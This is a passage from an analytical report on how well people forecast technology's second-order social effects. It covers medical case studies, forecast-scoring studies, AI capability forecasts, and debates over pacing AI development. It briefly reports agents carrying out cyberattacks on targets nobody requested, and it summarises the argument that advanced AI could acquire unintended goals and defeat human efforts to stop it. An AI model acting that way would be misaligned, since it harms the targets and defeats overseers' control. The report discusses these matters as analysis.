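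Home dialysis fits the dilemma better. In 2019 the federal government set a goal that 80 per cent of new patients with kidney failure would have home dialysis or a transplant by 2025. *Impact of a health system's population health implementation* puts home dialysis at only 14.5 per cent of treatment starts. That figure leaves out transplants, but it is still far below the goal. Thousands of clinics now depend on patients coming to them for dialysis, whereas a Korean clinic that stopped scanning necks lost some fees but could still use its scanner for other things.

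Collingridge advised preparing for such differences. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes his preference for decisions that are easy to correct and for keeping several technical options open. He favoured many small units over a few large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. The American dialysis industry shows that small units are not enough if they all depend on the same payment rule.

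*Social Control of Technological Risks* tests the dilemma on a wider set of cases by assessing separately how much people knew about a risk and how well they could control it. Collingridge had treated nuclear power as a leading example of the dilemma, but the article counts reactor operation as a success because a few competent organisations run the reactors with several layers of backup, which makes up for incomplete knowledge. It concedes that a few decades may be too short to judge rare disasters. The article lists three kinds of harm that are difficult to control. One is harm that depends on how people respond to a technology, because knowledge of it comes late and officials have to influence many separate users. Second-order effects are all of this kind, so the dilemma probably applies to them more than to a chemical leak or a failed reactor pump.

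### What the choice of cases cannot show

The twelve cases were chosen because researchers had studied them, so they cannot show how often new technologies have large second-order effects or how often forecasters miss them. Effects that nobody measured are absent. Most of the cases come from medicine, and many from the United States, where insurance claims and death records make changes easier to detect. A technology that slowly altered friendships or family life might leave no comparable record.

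The column on who foresaw each effect has a similar weakness, because "no known forecast" may only mean that nobody has found one. The strength of the evidence also varies between rows, which the table does not show. The evidence that ultrasound raised the share of boys in China is fairly strong, but the evidence that AI scribes raise medical bills, or that detection software weakens endoscopists' skills, is much weaker.

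The most serious objection to the six drivers is that, with six explanations available for twelve known outcomes, we would expect every case to fit at least one. A fair test would be to name the driver and predict the direction before a technology spreads, then count the errors.

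## How accurate forecasts of technology and society have been

In hindsight, it is easy to find someone who was right about ultrasound or cash machines. A fairer test is to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome and then score all of them, including those people would otherwise forget.

### Calibration, the Brier score and the "no change" forecast

A forecast of a 70 per cent chance of rain may have been reasonable even if the day stays dry, so forecasts have to be judged in large numbers. A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, with rain on about 70 of every 100 days given a 70 per cent chance. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30 per cent of days, someone who forecasts a 30 per cent chance every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which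 days to take an umbrella.

The Brier score also rewards telling the wet days from the dry ones. It takes the gap between the stated probability *f* and the result *x*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, squares the gap, and averages over all forecasts. A person who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores

(0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens, and

(0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 if it does not.

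A Brier score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Always forecasting 50 per cent earns 0.25. Squaring the errors gives forecasters a reason to be honest, because someone who believes the chance is 70 per cent gets the best score on average by saying 70 per cent rather than rounding up to sound confident.

A low score may only mean that the questions were easy. If five of 100 borders move over some period, a person who knows nothing about them and always forecasts "no change" scores 0.05. Forecasters show skill only when they beat a simple baseline, such as always forecasting no change or extending the recent trend.

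### Social trends and individual lives

Social scientists mostly failed that test in two tournaments led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann and described in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023). In spring 2020, 86 teams received just over three years of American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias, and forecast the measures they chose for each month of the following year. The organisers compared these forecasts with those of 802 members of the public and with three simple statistical methods: the historical average, a random walk from the latest value, and a straight trend line.

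The scientists beat all three methods on only one of the 12 measures, openly stated bias about gender and careers. Overall they were no more accurate than the public, though they did better on four measures. In a second round six months later, 120 teams with newer data beat the three methods on five measures, but their errors on polarisation were about twice those of the trend line.

The simple methods also used only earlier data, so the unusual conditions of the pandemic in 2020 do not excuse the result. Teams did better if they had published on the subject, used simpler models and relied on past data. Only one of the top teams in the first round was also among the winners of the second, which suggests that winning depended a good deal on luck.

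Predicting what happens to individuals has been no easier. In 2020 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues published the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, which used data from a study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since a child's birth. They gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables from the child's first nine years and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as the child's school grades and whether the family had faced eviction. Salganik's group scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

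The measure was *R*², the share of the variation in an outcome that a model explains. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average for all families. The best models reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A basic regression with four variables did almost as well, so the thousands of extra variables and the machine learning methods added little.

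This result limits predictions about individuals more than predictions about totals. The actuaries who estimated the cost of the dialysis programme in 1972 did not need to know whose kidneys would fail. Errors about individuals cancel in a total if they are unrelated, but not if everyone responds to the same new product or payment rule, as happens with many second-order effects.

### Forecasts over 25 years

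Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, began collecting experts' political forecasts in the 1980s. In his main study, specialists struggled to do better than experts from other fields, and accuracy fell as the forecasts reached further ahead. Most forecasts covered five years or less. He also asked a few people for longer-range forecasts, and the last of the 25-year ones came due in 2022.

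In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups judged how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged the likelihood of 40 possible secessions and border changes. The table gives average Brier scores over the three periods. The last column gives the score for always stating the average frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

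| | Subject experts | Other forecasters | Average frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.08 |
| Borders and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.13 |

Both groups beat a baseline built with hindsight, so people can forecast decades ahead with some skill. Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders. Errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, by about 0.002 per year for nuclear weapons and 0.005 for borders, or roughly 0.04 and 0.10 over the 20 years between the shortest and longest forecasts.

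This evidence is thin, however, because only four of the 1988 forecasters counted as experts and their advantage depends on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, the only ones that became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters what they call a sporting chance. A country needs years to build a bomb, and outsiders can often see the programme, whereas a change in how doctors fill in bills gives much less notice.

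### Technology forecasts since the 1960s

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes their book as one of the most famous and respected works of its kind. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002 with a panel of judges, who decided that fewer than half the innovations had arrived on time. About 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had, probably because forecasters could extend steady trends in cost and performance in those fields.

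Kahn and Wiener gave no probabilities, but "very likely" can hardly mean less than even odds. Suppose it meant 80 per cent and that 45 of the 100 innovations arrived. Their Brier score would be

0.45 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.37,

which is worse than the 0.25 they could have earned by saying 50 per cent every time. They expected too much of technology in general while being nearly right about computers.

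In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published a broader review of past forecasts, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. He includes Albright's study among several with too many weaknesses to support firm conclusions. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. A forecaster in 1964 predicted "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable". Other forecasts are precise, but nobody kept the statistics needed to check them. Few forecasters stated a probability, and hardly any study compared forecasts with a baseline. In most cases no one had planned to check the results, so forecasters had little reason to take care. Muehlhauser commissioned a new study, which had many of the same problems.

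One of his precise examples shows why the baseline matters. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the atmosphere at 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, an error of less than 3 per cent. But the level was already about 327 in 1972, so the forecast rise was 53 and the actual rise about 43. The forecast therefore overestimated the rise by nearly a quarter.

EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* lists a later review by Holden Karnofsky, who calls the track record of futurists "fine" in its title. Karnofsky used scored predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. These predictions also lacked probabilities, so the review can count hits and misses but not measure calibration.

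### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

Recent AI forecasts are easier to score, because many give a number, a date and a probability. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit group that Tetlock helped found, brought together 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in the subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

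The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities the two groups had given to the results AI later achieved on four tests.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

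The four results were not independent, since faster progress in AI would raise every score at once. The superforecasters' errors in the table are therefore closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. Multiplying their figures gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would happen, but that calculation assumes independence.

The same forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

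Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Their individual forecasts, though, were no more accurate than assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, with weak evidence that it beat assuming no change and none that it beat extending the trend. The institute also found almost no relation between people's accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100, so short-range accuracy did not show whose long-range forecasts to trust.

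Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts made over the previous 18 months, including his own, and found that most groups still underestimated the pace of AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most and AI experts by less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Events that the leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

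The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the problems on the list. Todd had put the chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

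Todd blames two mistakes for his underestimates of progress. He expected progress, which had sped up in 2024, to slow partway back towards the older trend. He also thought of benchmark scores as rising by equal steps, when early progress is closer to multiplication. On that view, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large an advance as one from 10 to 20, so a low score can become a high one quickly.

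His selection is not a random sample, and he had some interest in the result because he had publicly argued that AI would advance fast. His verdict on company leaders is also a rule of thumb rather than a score. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a counterexample. The median forecasts in one survey were close on four benchmarks and badly wrong only on a test of hacking skill, where they were 20 percentage points too low.

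The institute's newer panel has raised its expectations but still had trouble anticipating the pace of AI progress. In April and May, the institute surveyed the panel for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, measuring length by the time a skilled person takes. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a new model had reached 3.1 hours.

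According to Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, some researchers think this run of errors could be a single piece of bad luck. Others think the usual method, which starts from how often similar things happened in the past and adjusts a little, does not suit AI. The second explanation looks stronger now than it did in 2025, because forecasters have had several chances to correct themselves and most of their errors have still been in the same direction.

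### Capability, adoption and social effects

Forecasts of what AI can do, how many people will use it, and how its use will affect society are three different kinds of forecast. The first four rows below come from Todd. The last comes from *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026), which reviews a scenario about the world in 2026 that the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021.

| Kind | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
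|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Todd: 32% on the FrontierMath test by end of 2026 | 94% by September | Far too low |
| Adoption | Most forecasters: AI assists with 4% of work tasks by end of 2025 | 5.7% | Too low |
| Adoption | Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July | Too low |
| Social effect | Most forecasters: no large effect on GDP or employment yet | None so far | About right |
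| Social effect | Kokotajlo: a big surge in AI propaganda | Smaller than expected | Too high |

Forecasters badly underestimated capability and, to a lesser extent, adoption. They were right about some social effects and overestimated others. Kokotajlo foresaw chatbots that would reason in notes to themselves and then act as agents, but he also expected the internet to split into separate ideological systems, and AI to change people's political views more than it has. Similarly, Hinton's forecast about radiologists was much more accurate about what the software would do than about what would happen to the jobs.

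Nardo's examples come from two scenarios by overlapping groups of writers, which is too few to establish a rule. The success on GDP and employment also deserves less credit than it seems to, because a forecast of "no large effect yet" does well every year until the change arrives. That success doesn't show whether the forecasters would have recognised the year when the forecast would fail.

### AI systems as forecasters

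AI systems have become good at short-range forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute must estimate how superforecasters would do on today's questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute itself accepts that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and planned to collect new human forecasts this autumn.

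Other contests compare people and machines on the same current questions. In September an AI system won the forecasting site Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals finished ahead of a team of the ten best bots in a separate Metaculus contest, but chance could easily explain the small margin. People and AI systems are roughly level on questions that resolve within months, but nobody has yet been able to score an AI system's forecasts over decades.

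Second-order forecasts are also harder to make because they compare what will happen *if* people adopt a technology with what would have happened otherwise. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. Questions about causes are even harder to score, because only one of the two outcomes ever occurs. The institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on a strategy game, in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play again.

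### How few second-order forecasts anyone can score

Hardly any properly scored forecasts concern second-order effects. Tournament questions are mainly about test results, prices, wars and trends in opinion, whose outcomes are published. In the twelve cases compared earlier, the Bureau of Labor Statistics forecast teller jobs and Medicare's actuaries forecast spending, each with a number and a date but no probability. Most of the other forecasters gave only a direction or a vague date.

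Current surveys about AI have the same weakness. In the institute's 2026 panel, 68 per cent of experts expected AI to make Americans worse at forming meaningful relationships over the next 20 years, and 73 per cent expected it to make them better at solving problems. The questions specify a direction of change and a period, but the survey report includes no measure of a meaningful relationship that someone could check in 2046.

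Some questions are more precise. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a round that included questions about hiring at technology companies, and the 2022 tournament asked what share of people in rich countries will be in the labour force in 2030. Official statistics will show that share, but not how much of any change was due to AI. A forecast of AI's effect would need to predict a comparison. For example, it could give a 70 per cent chance that by 2030 hospitals with AI scribes will have raised their share of top-level bills by at least 3 percentage points more than similar hospitals without them. Researchers could then score the forecast with a difference-in-differences study if enough hospitals still had no AI scribes.

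## What this implies for confidence about advanced AI

The cases and the scored forecasts suggest an argument about advanced AI:

1. People predicted the institutional effects of narrow technologies poorly.
2. Advanced AI would affect many institutions at once, and faster.
3. So nobody should be very confident of any specific social outcome of advanced AI, good or bad.

The first premise is too broad. In the twelve cases, people could often foresee the direction of an effect but mainly failed to predict its size, timing and place.

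The premise also rests on selected cases, which cannot show how often predictions fail. The forecasting tournaments partly avoid this problem because their organisers set the questions before anyone knew the answers. Social scientists still mostly failed to beat simple statistical methods. Those questions were about trends, and second-order effects are probably harder to forecast.

### Many institutions, faster

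Purdue's new tablet changed one drug market, but advanced AI could enter hospitals, banks, courts and schools in the same few years. Changes in one would affect the others. Five institutions form 10 pairs that might interact, and 20 form 190. Most pairs may not matter, but a forecaster doesn't know in advance which ones do. In China, for example, birth limits made the effect of ultrasound much larger, and someone who studied only the scanners would have missed this.

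Simultaneous change also makes it harder to learn AI's effects afterwards, because few places without AI remain for comparison. One advantage is that institutions can restrain each other. For example, insurers already use AI to challenge bills that hospitals produce with AI.

The evidence for rapid change is stronger for AI itself than for its social effects. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in only four years. He describes political institutions as very slow by comparison. Hospitals, too, may take years to reorganise around software built in months.

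If social change did speed up, some effects would be easier to see. Researchers noticed the switch from OxyContin to heroin quickly, partly because it was so abrupt. But surveys, court cases and new laws would take as long as before, so more of the change would happen before anyone could correct it.

### Whether AI could improve the forecasts

AI systems are now roughly as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. They could probably have prevented some of the failures in the twelve cases. An AI system asked in 1999 what would happen if Korean clinics screened healthy people for thyroid cancer could have found the Finnish autopsy study and multiplied its rate of undiagnosed cancers by the number of people to be screened.

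Other failures would be harder to prevent. Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that even very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead, because small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every month, measuring the starting point 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten months, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. In a footnote, Amodei gives the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's counterargument that companies such as Walmart and Uber may be starting to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could.

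People would also act on the forecasts. If hospitals, insurers and the government all consulted good AI forecasters, each would have to predict what the others would do with the advice. AI may therefore help more by spotting an effect early in medical or financial records than by predicting it years ahead.

AI may differ in kind from scanners and cash machines, which would make those cases of little use in predicting its effects. But that would not justify more confidence in the predictions. Anyone who sets the precedents aside needs another basis for confidence, such as a theory of how AI systems or institutions will behave.

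### Five steps and five routes

The argument cannot justify low confidence in every claim, because if a claim is unlikely, its denial is likely. How much doubt a claim deserves depends largely on how many things have to go a particular way for it to come true.

Take the forecast that AI will lower a country's health spending. Five things might all have to happen: the software works, hospitals buy it, doctors use it, the work takes fewer paid hours, and insurers pay less as a result. If each has an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is

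0.8⁵ = 0.33, or 33 per cent.

Now take the forecast that AI will cause at least one serious second-order harm in medicine. It might do so through lost skills, overdiagnosis, inflated bills, missed errors or unequal access. If each of these five routes has only a 20 per cent chance and they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is

1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 0.67, or 67 per cent.

So a forecast that requires several steps can be improbable even when each step is likely, and one that could come true by any of several unlikely routes can be probable. Both results are sensitive to the inputs. If each step has a 90 per cent chance, the first forecast rises to 59 per cent, and if each route has a 10 per cent chance, the second falls to 41 per cent.

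These estimates also assume that the events are independent of each other. If the same circumstances decided all five routes, so that either all of them led to harm or none did, the chance of harm would be 20 per cent instead of 67 per cent. RAND's forecast of savings from electronic records depended on a set of conditions, and several of them failed because of the way insurers paid.

A sceptic can make any forecast look very unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, and an alarmed writer can make disaster look certain by adding enough routes to it. It helps to ask whether each step is necessary and whether each route would still be open if the others were closed.

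### A century of medicine in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei forecasts that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would run as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

He reasons that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Scientists had known of the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. He therefore thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come ten times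 as fast.

He doubts that they could go 100 times as fast, because cells and animals grow at their own pace and some experiments have to be done in sequence. He considers clinical trials a smaller obstacle. They are slow mainly because most new drugs barely work, and regulators approved the Covid-19 vaccines, which worked very well, in nine months.

Most of these predictions concern first-order effects. The medical cases give little reason to doubt that a technology can do what it was built to do, but they raise more doubt about what follows. Amodei is especially excited about drugs that would stop cancer at its earliest stage, and he thinks that both deaths and new cases could fall by 95 per cent. In South Korea, screening for early thyroid cancer increased diagnoses 15-fold. A gentle drug would do less harm than surgery, but doctors would still prescribe it to many people who had never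 been in danger, and recorded cases could rise.

Amodei also forecasts that Medicare's finances would be "radically improved", because the ratio of working-age to retired people would change. This second-order forecast depends on a political decision. Someone who works from 20 to 65 and dies at 80 spends one year in retirement for every three at work. If people lived to 150, as he thinks possible, and still retired at 65, they would spend nearly two years in retirement for every year at work. Funding Medicare would then require people to work much longer or the economy to grow much faster. Amodei expects faster growth, but Congress would still have to decide when benefits begin.

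Amodei describes his essay as a picture of what could happen if everything goes right, so the whole essay is a forecast with many steps. Consistent with the cases in this report, he is less confident about government than about biology, and he calls the future of work "fuzzier and harder to predict in advance".

Amodei's later writing puts more emphasis on the dangers of AI. In January 2026 he published a companion essay about them, *The Adolescence of Technology* (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*). In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower development, though he still believed that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

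His view of AI's role in building better AI had changed more. In 2024 he had expected it to matter less than people might imagine, but he now wrote that it had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

### How fast organisations change

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product, persuading an organisation to adopt it, and spreading it through society. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they think the effects would arrive slowly even if the methods improved arbitrarily fast.

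Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a finding that 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

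"AI as Normal Technology" argues that safety concerns make medicine slower to adopt AI. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

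Radiology fits this account well because American payment rules still require a doctor. Thyroid scanning fits it less well because Korean clinics sold the scans outside the national programme, without the checks that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on.

Slow adoption also does not guarantee that anyone will notice a problem early. More than a decade passed between the spread of thyroid scans and the public warning in 2014. Slow adoption helps only if someone measures its effects along the way.

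Narayanan and Kapoor present their forecast as the median outcome and give no probabilities. They decline to look beyond the period they describe, arguing that trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution would not have been useful. This limit is reasonable and close to Popper's argument, but it means their essay is not evidence against more extreme outcomes later. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply by oliviahelens, suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain its readership, but it does not affect whether the forecast is right.

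Their later work has clarified the thesis more than changed it. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed some users in 2025, they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers won over by that disappointment might have misunderstood the thesis. In 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they separated their argument about jobs from their argument about misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. Slow adoption is therefore a reason to expect gradual changes in employment, but not to expect few cyberattacks.

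### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) is less reassuring about slow change. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to pay workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers who will obey.

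If AI did most of the work that institutions now need people to do, those institutions could prosper without serving people, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Competition would push firms and governments in this direction, because those that kept people in charge would fall behind.

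They also think that remedies could make matters worse. For example, if a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would replace lost wages, but citizens would then rely on the government for money while it no longer needed their taxes.

The cases support part of this account. Dialysis companies and hospital billing departments grew around what Medicare and insurers paid for, which was often different from what patients needed. Some of the recoveries came from people whose cooperation institutions needed. Korean surgeons could not operate on patients who stayed away, and the shortage of girls in South Korea ended mainly because parents wanted daughters. Kulveit and colleagues would expect this kind of correction to weaken once institutions no longer needed those people.

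None of the twelve cases tests the central claim, because people remained necessary in all of them. The law can keep people in a job that machines partly do, as it has with radiologists. But Mitchell Katz wants to replace many of them, which is an example of the pressure on such laws that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

Kulveit and colleagues call the risk that AI causes a permanent loss of human influence "substantial", but they don't give a number. Such a loss requires at least that institutions now serve people largely because they need them, that AI removes this need, that voting and other deliberate controls then fail, and that nothing reverses the loss. If each of these four conditions had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be 41 per cent. The loss could start in the economy, in culture or in government, but Kulveit and colleagues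 expect trouble in one to spread to the others, so these routes are not independent.

A later critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), points out that gradual scenarios of this kind assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. This assumption is questionable because mass unemployment or political unrest might interrupt that progress. An interruption would give people time to respond, though they might not respond well.

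### Endpoints and paths

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are far more confident. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that an endpoint can be easier to predict than the path to it. A beginner playing chess against a champion cannot predict the champion's moves but can safely predict that the champion will win. They believe that if anyone builds AI much more capable than people with methods like today's, it would acquire goals that nobody intended and defeat any human attempt to stop it. They tell a story of how this might happen but do not offer its details as a forecast.

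Yudkowsky and Soares would probably say that the twelve cases have little bearing on their claim. The second-order effects in those cases came from people responding to a tool, whereas the claim is about a machine that pursues its own goals.

Endpoints were easier to predict in some of these cases than in others. The autopsy studies were enough to predict that mass scanning would find many thyroid tumours, whichever clinics sold the scans. But South Korea's shortage of girls looked likely to last in 1990 and then ended. A 1985 forecast that machines would reduce the number of bank tellers would have been wrong for more than 20 years, until the number fell, mostly because of a different machine.

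Endpoints seem predictable when one force clearly outweighs the others. In chess, the rules are fixed and both players are known to want to win. Yudkowsky and Soares have to argue for the equivalent conditions: that training would produce unintended goals, that people would not find and correct them in time, and that the AI would be strong enough to win. If all three hold, many routes lead to the outcome they predict, and not knowing which one will occur doesn't make that outcome less likely. But the prediction depends on every condition, so doubt about any of them makes it less certain. Amodei, for example, believes companies can build such AI safely.

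### Why good and bad effects need not cancel

When social outcomes are uncertain, good and bad surprises that are equally likely cancel out on average only if they are also equally large. If a technology has an even chance of saving 10,000 lives or causing 30,000 deaths, the average result is a net loss of 10,000 lives.

Even when total gains and losses balance, they may fall on different people, as they did when ultrasound spread in India. One may also be permanent while the other is temporary.

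Delay can also do harm, even when AI's consequences are uncertain. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI would find a cure that saves 48,000 lives a year, a precaution that delays the cure by four months would lead to 16,000 more deaths.

Suppose also that releasing the same AI without the precaution would change how hospitals work, causing 5,000 deaths a year until somebody discovers the harm and reverses the change. The delay prevents more deaths than it causes only if it is likely enough to prevent this harm.

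| Time until the harm is reversed | Lives lost to the harm | Chance of prevention needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 15,000 | No chance is high enough |
| 12 years | 60,000 | 27% |
| 50 years | 250,000 | 6% |

The last column is 16,000 divided by the number of lives lost to the harm. If the harm were only 50 per cent likely, the delay would have to be twice as effective at preventing it. A harm's duration therefore matters as much as its severity in a single year. In the cases, people corrected some effects within a few years, while for-profit dialysis chains have lasted for decades.

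Decision-makers can usually delay some parts of a change without delaying the rest. A health service could approve the cure at once but change how hospitals work in only a few places at first, which would also create a comparison group. South Korea could have counted thyroid biopsies and operations from the start without postponing anyone's treatment.

### Waiting periods

The Collingridge dilemma suggests making time to learn while change is still easy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Amodei proposes five principles for American law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and limits on the overall pace of development.

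The proposed speed limit is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to make future models more capable. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that safety research would be exempt. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

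Several critics think this is much too little. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects with its own model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Postponing the training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

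Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model, so their result is not independent confirmation. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. In September, Amodei had hoped for "an extra year or two". The estimated delays are short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

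Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic's plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on superintelligence instead, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

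Others doubt that anyone could check Anthropic's voluntary measures. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work. The company had listed its shares 11 days before the essay appeared, which gave it an interest in looking responsible. A law requiring outside inspections would address this objection better than a promise.

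A common objection to slowing American AI development is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese companies six to seven months behind and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work closely. If these estimates are right, an American slowdown would slow China too, and the United States would not necessarily lose its lead by delaying a few months. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, which would require an international agreement.

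Narayanan and Kapoor are more worried about government power. They think limits on what companies may release have serious drawbacks and are likely to escalate, and they doubt that such limits could delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by more than a few months. They would rather build resilience, for example by helping to defend hospitals and power grids against attacks.

For second-order effects, the length of the delay matters more than any of these disputes. The switch to heroin was discovered faster than any other effect in the twelve cases, and that took about two years. A delay of two to five months could give engineers time to test a model, which is Amodei's main purpose, but it would be too short to learn how hospitals or employers would respond to the model.

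### Incident reports

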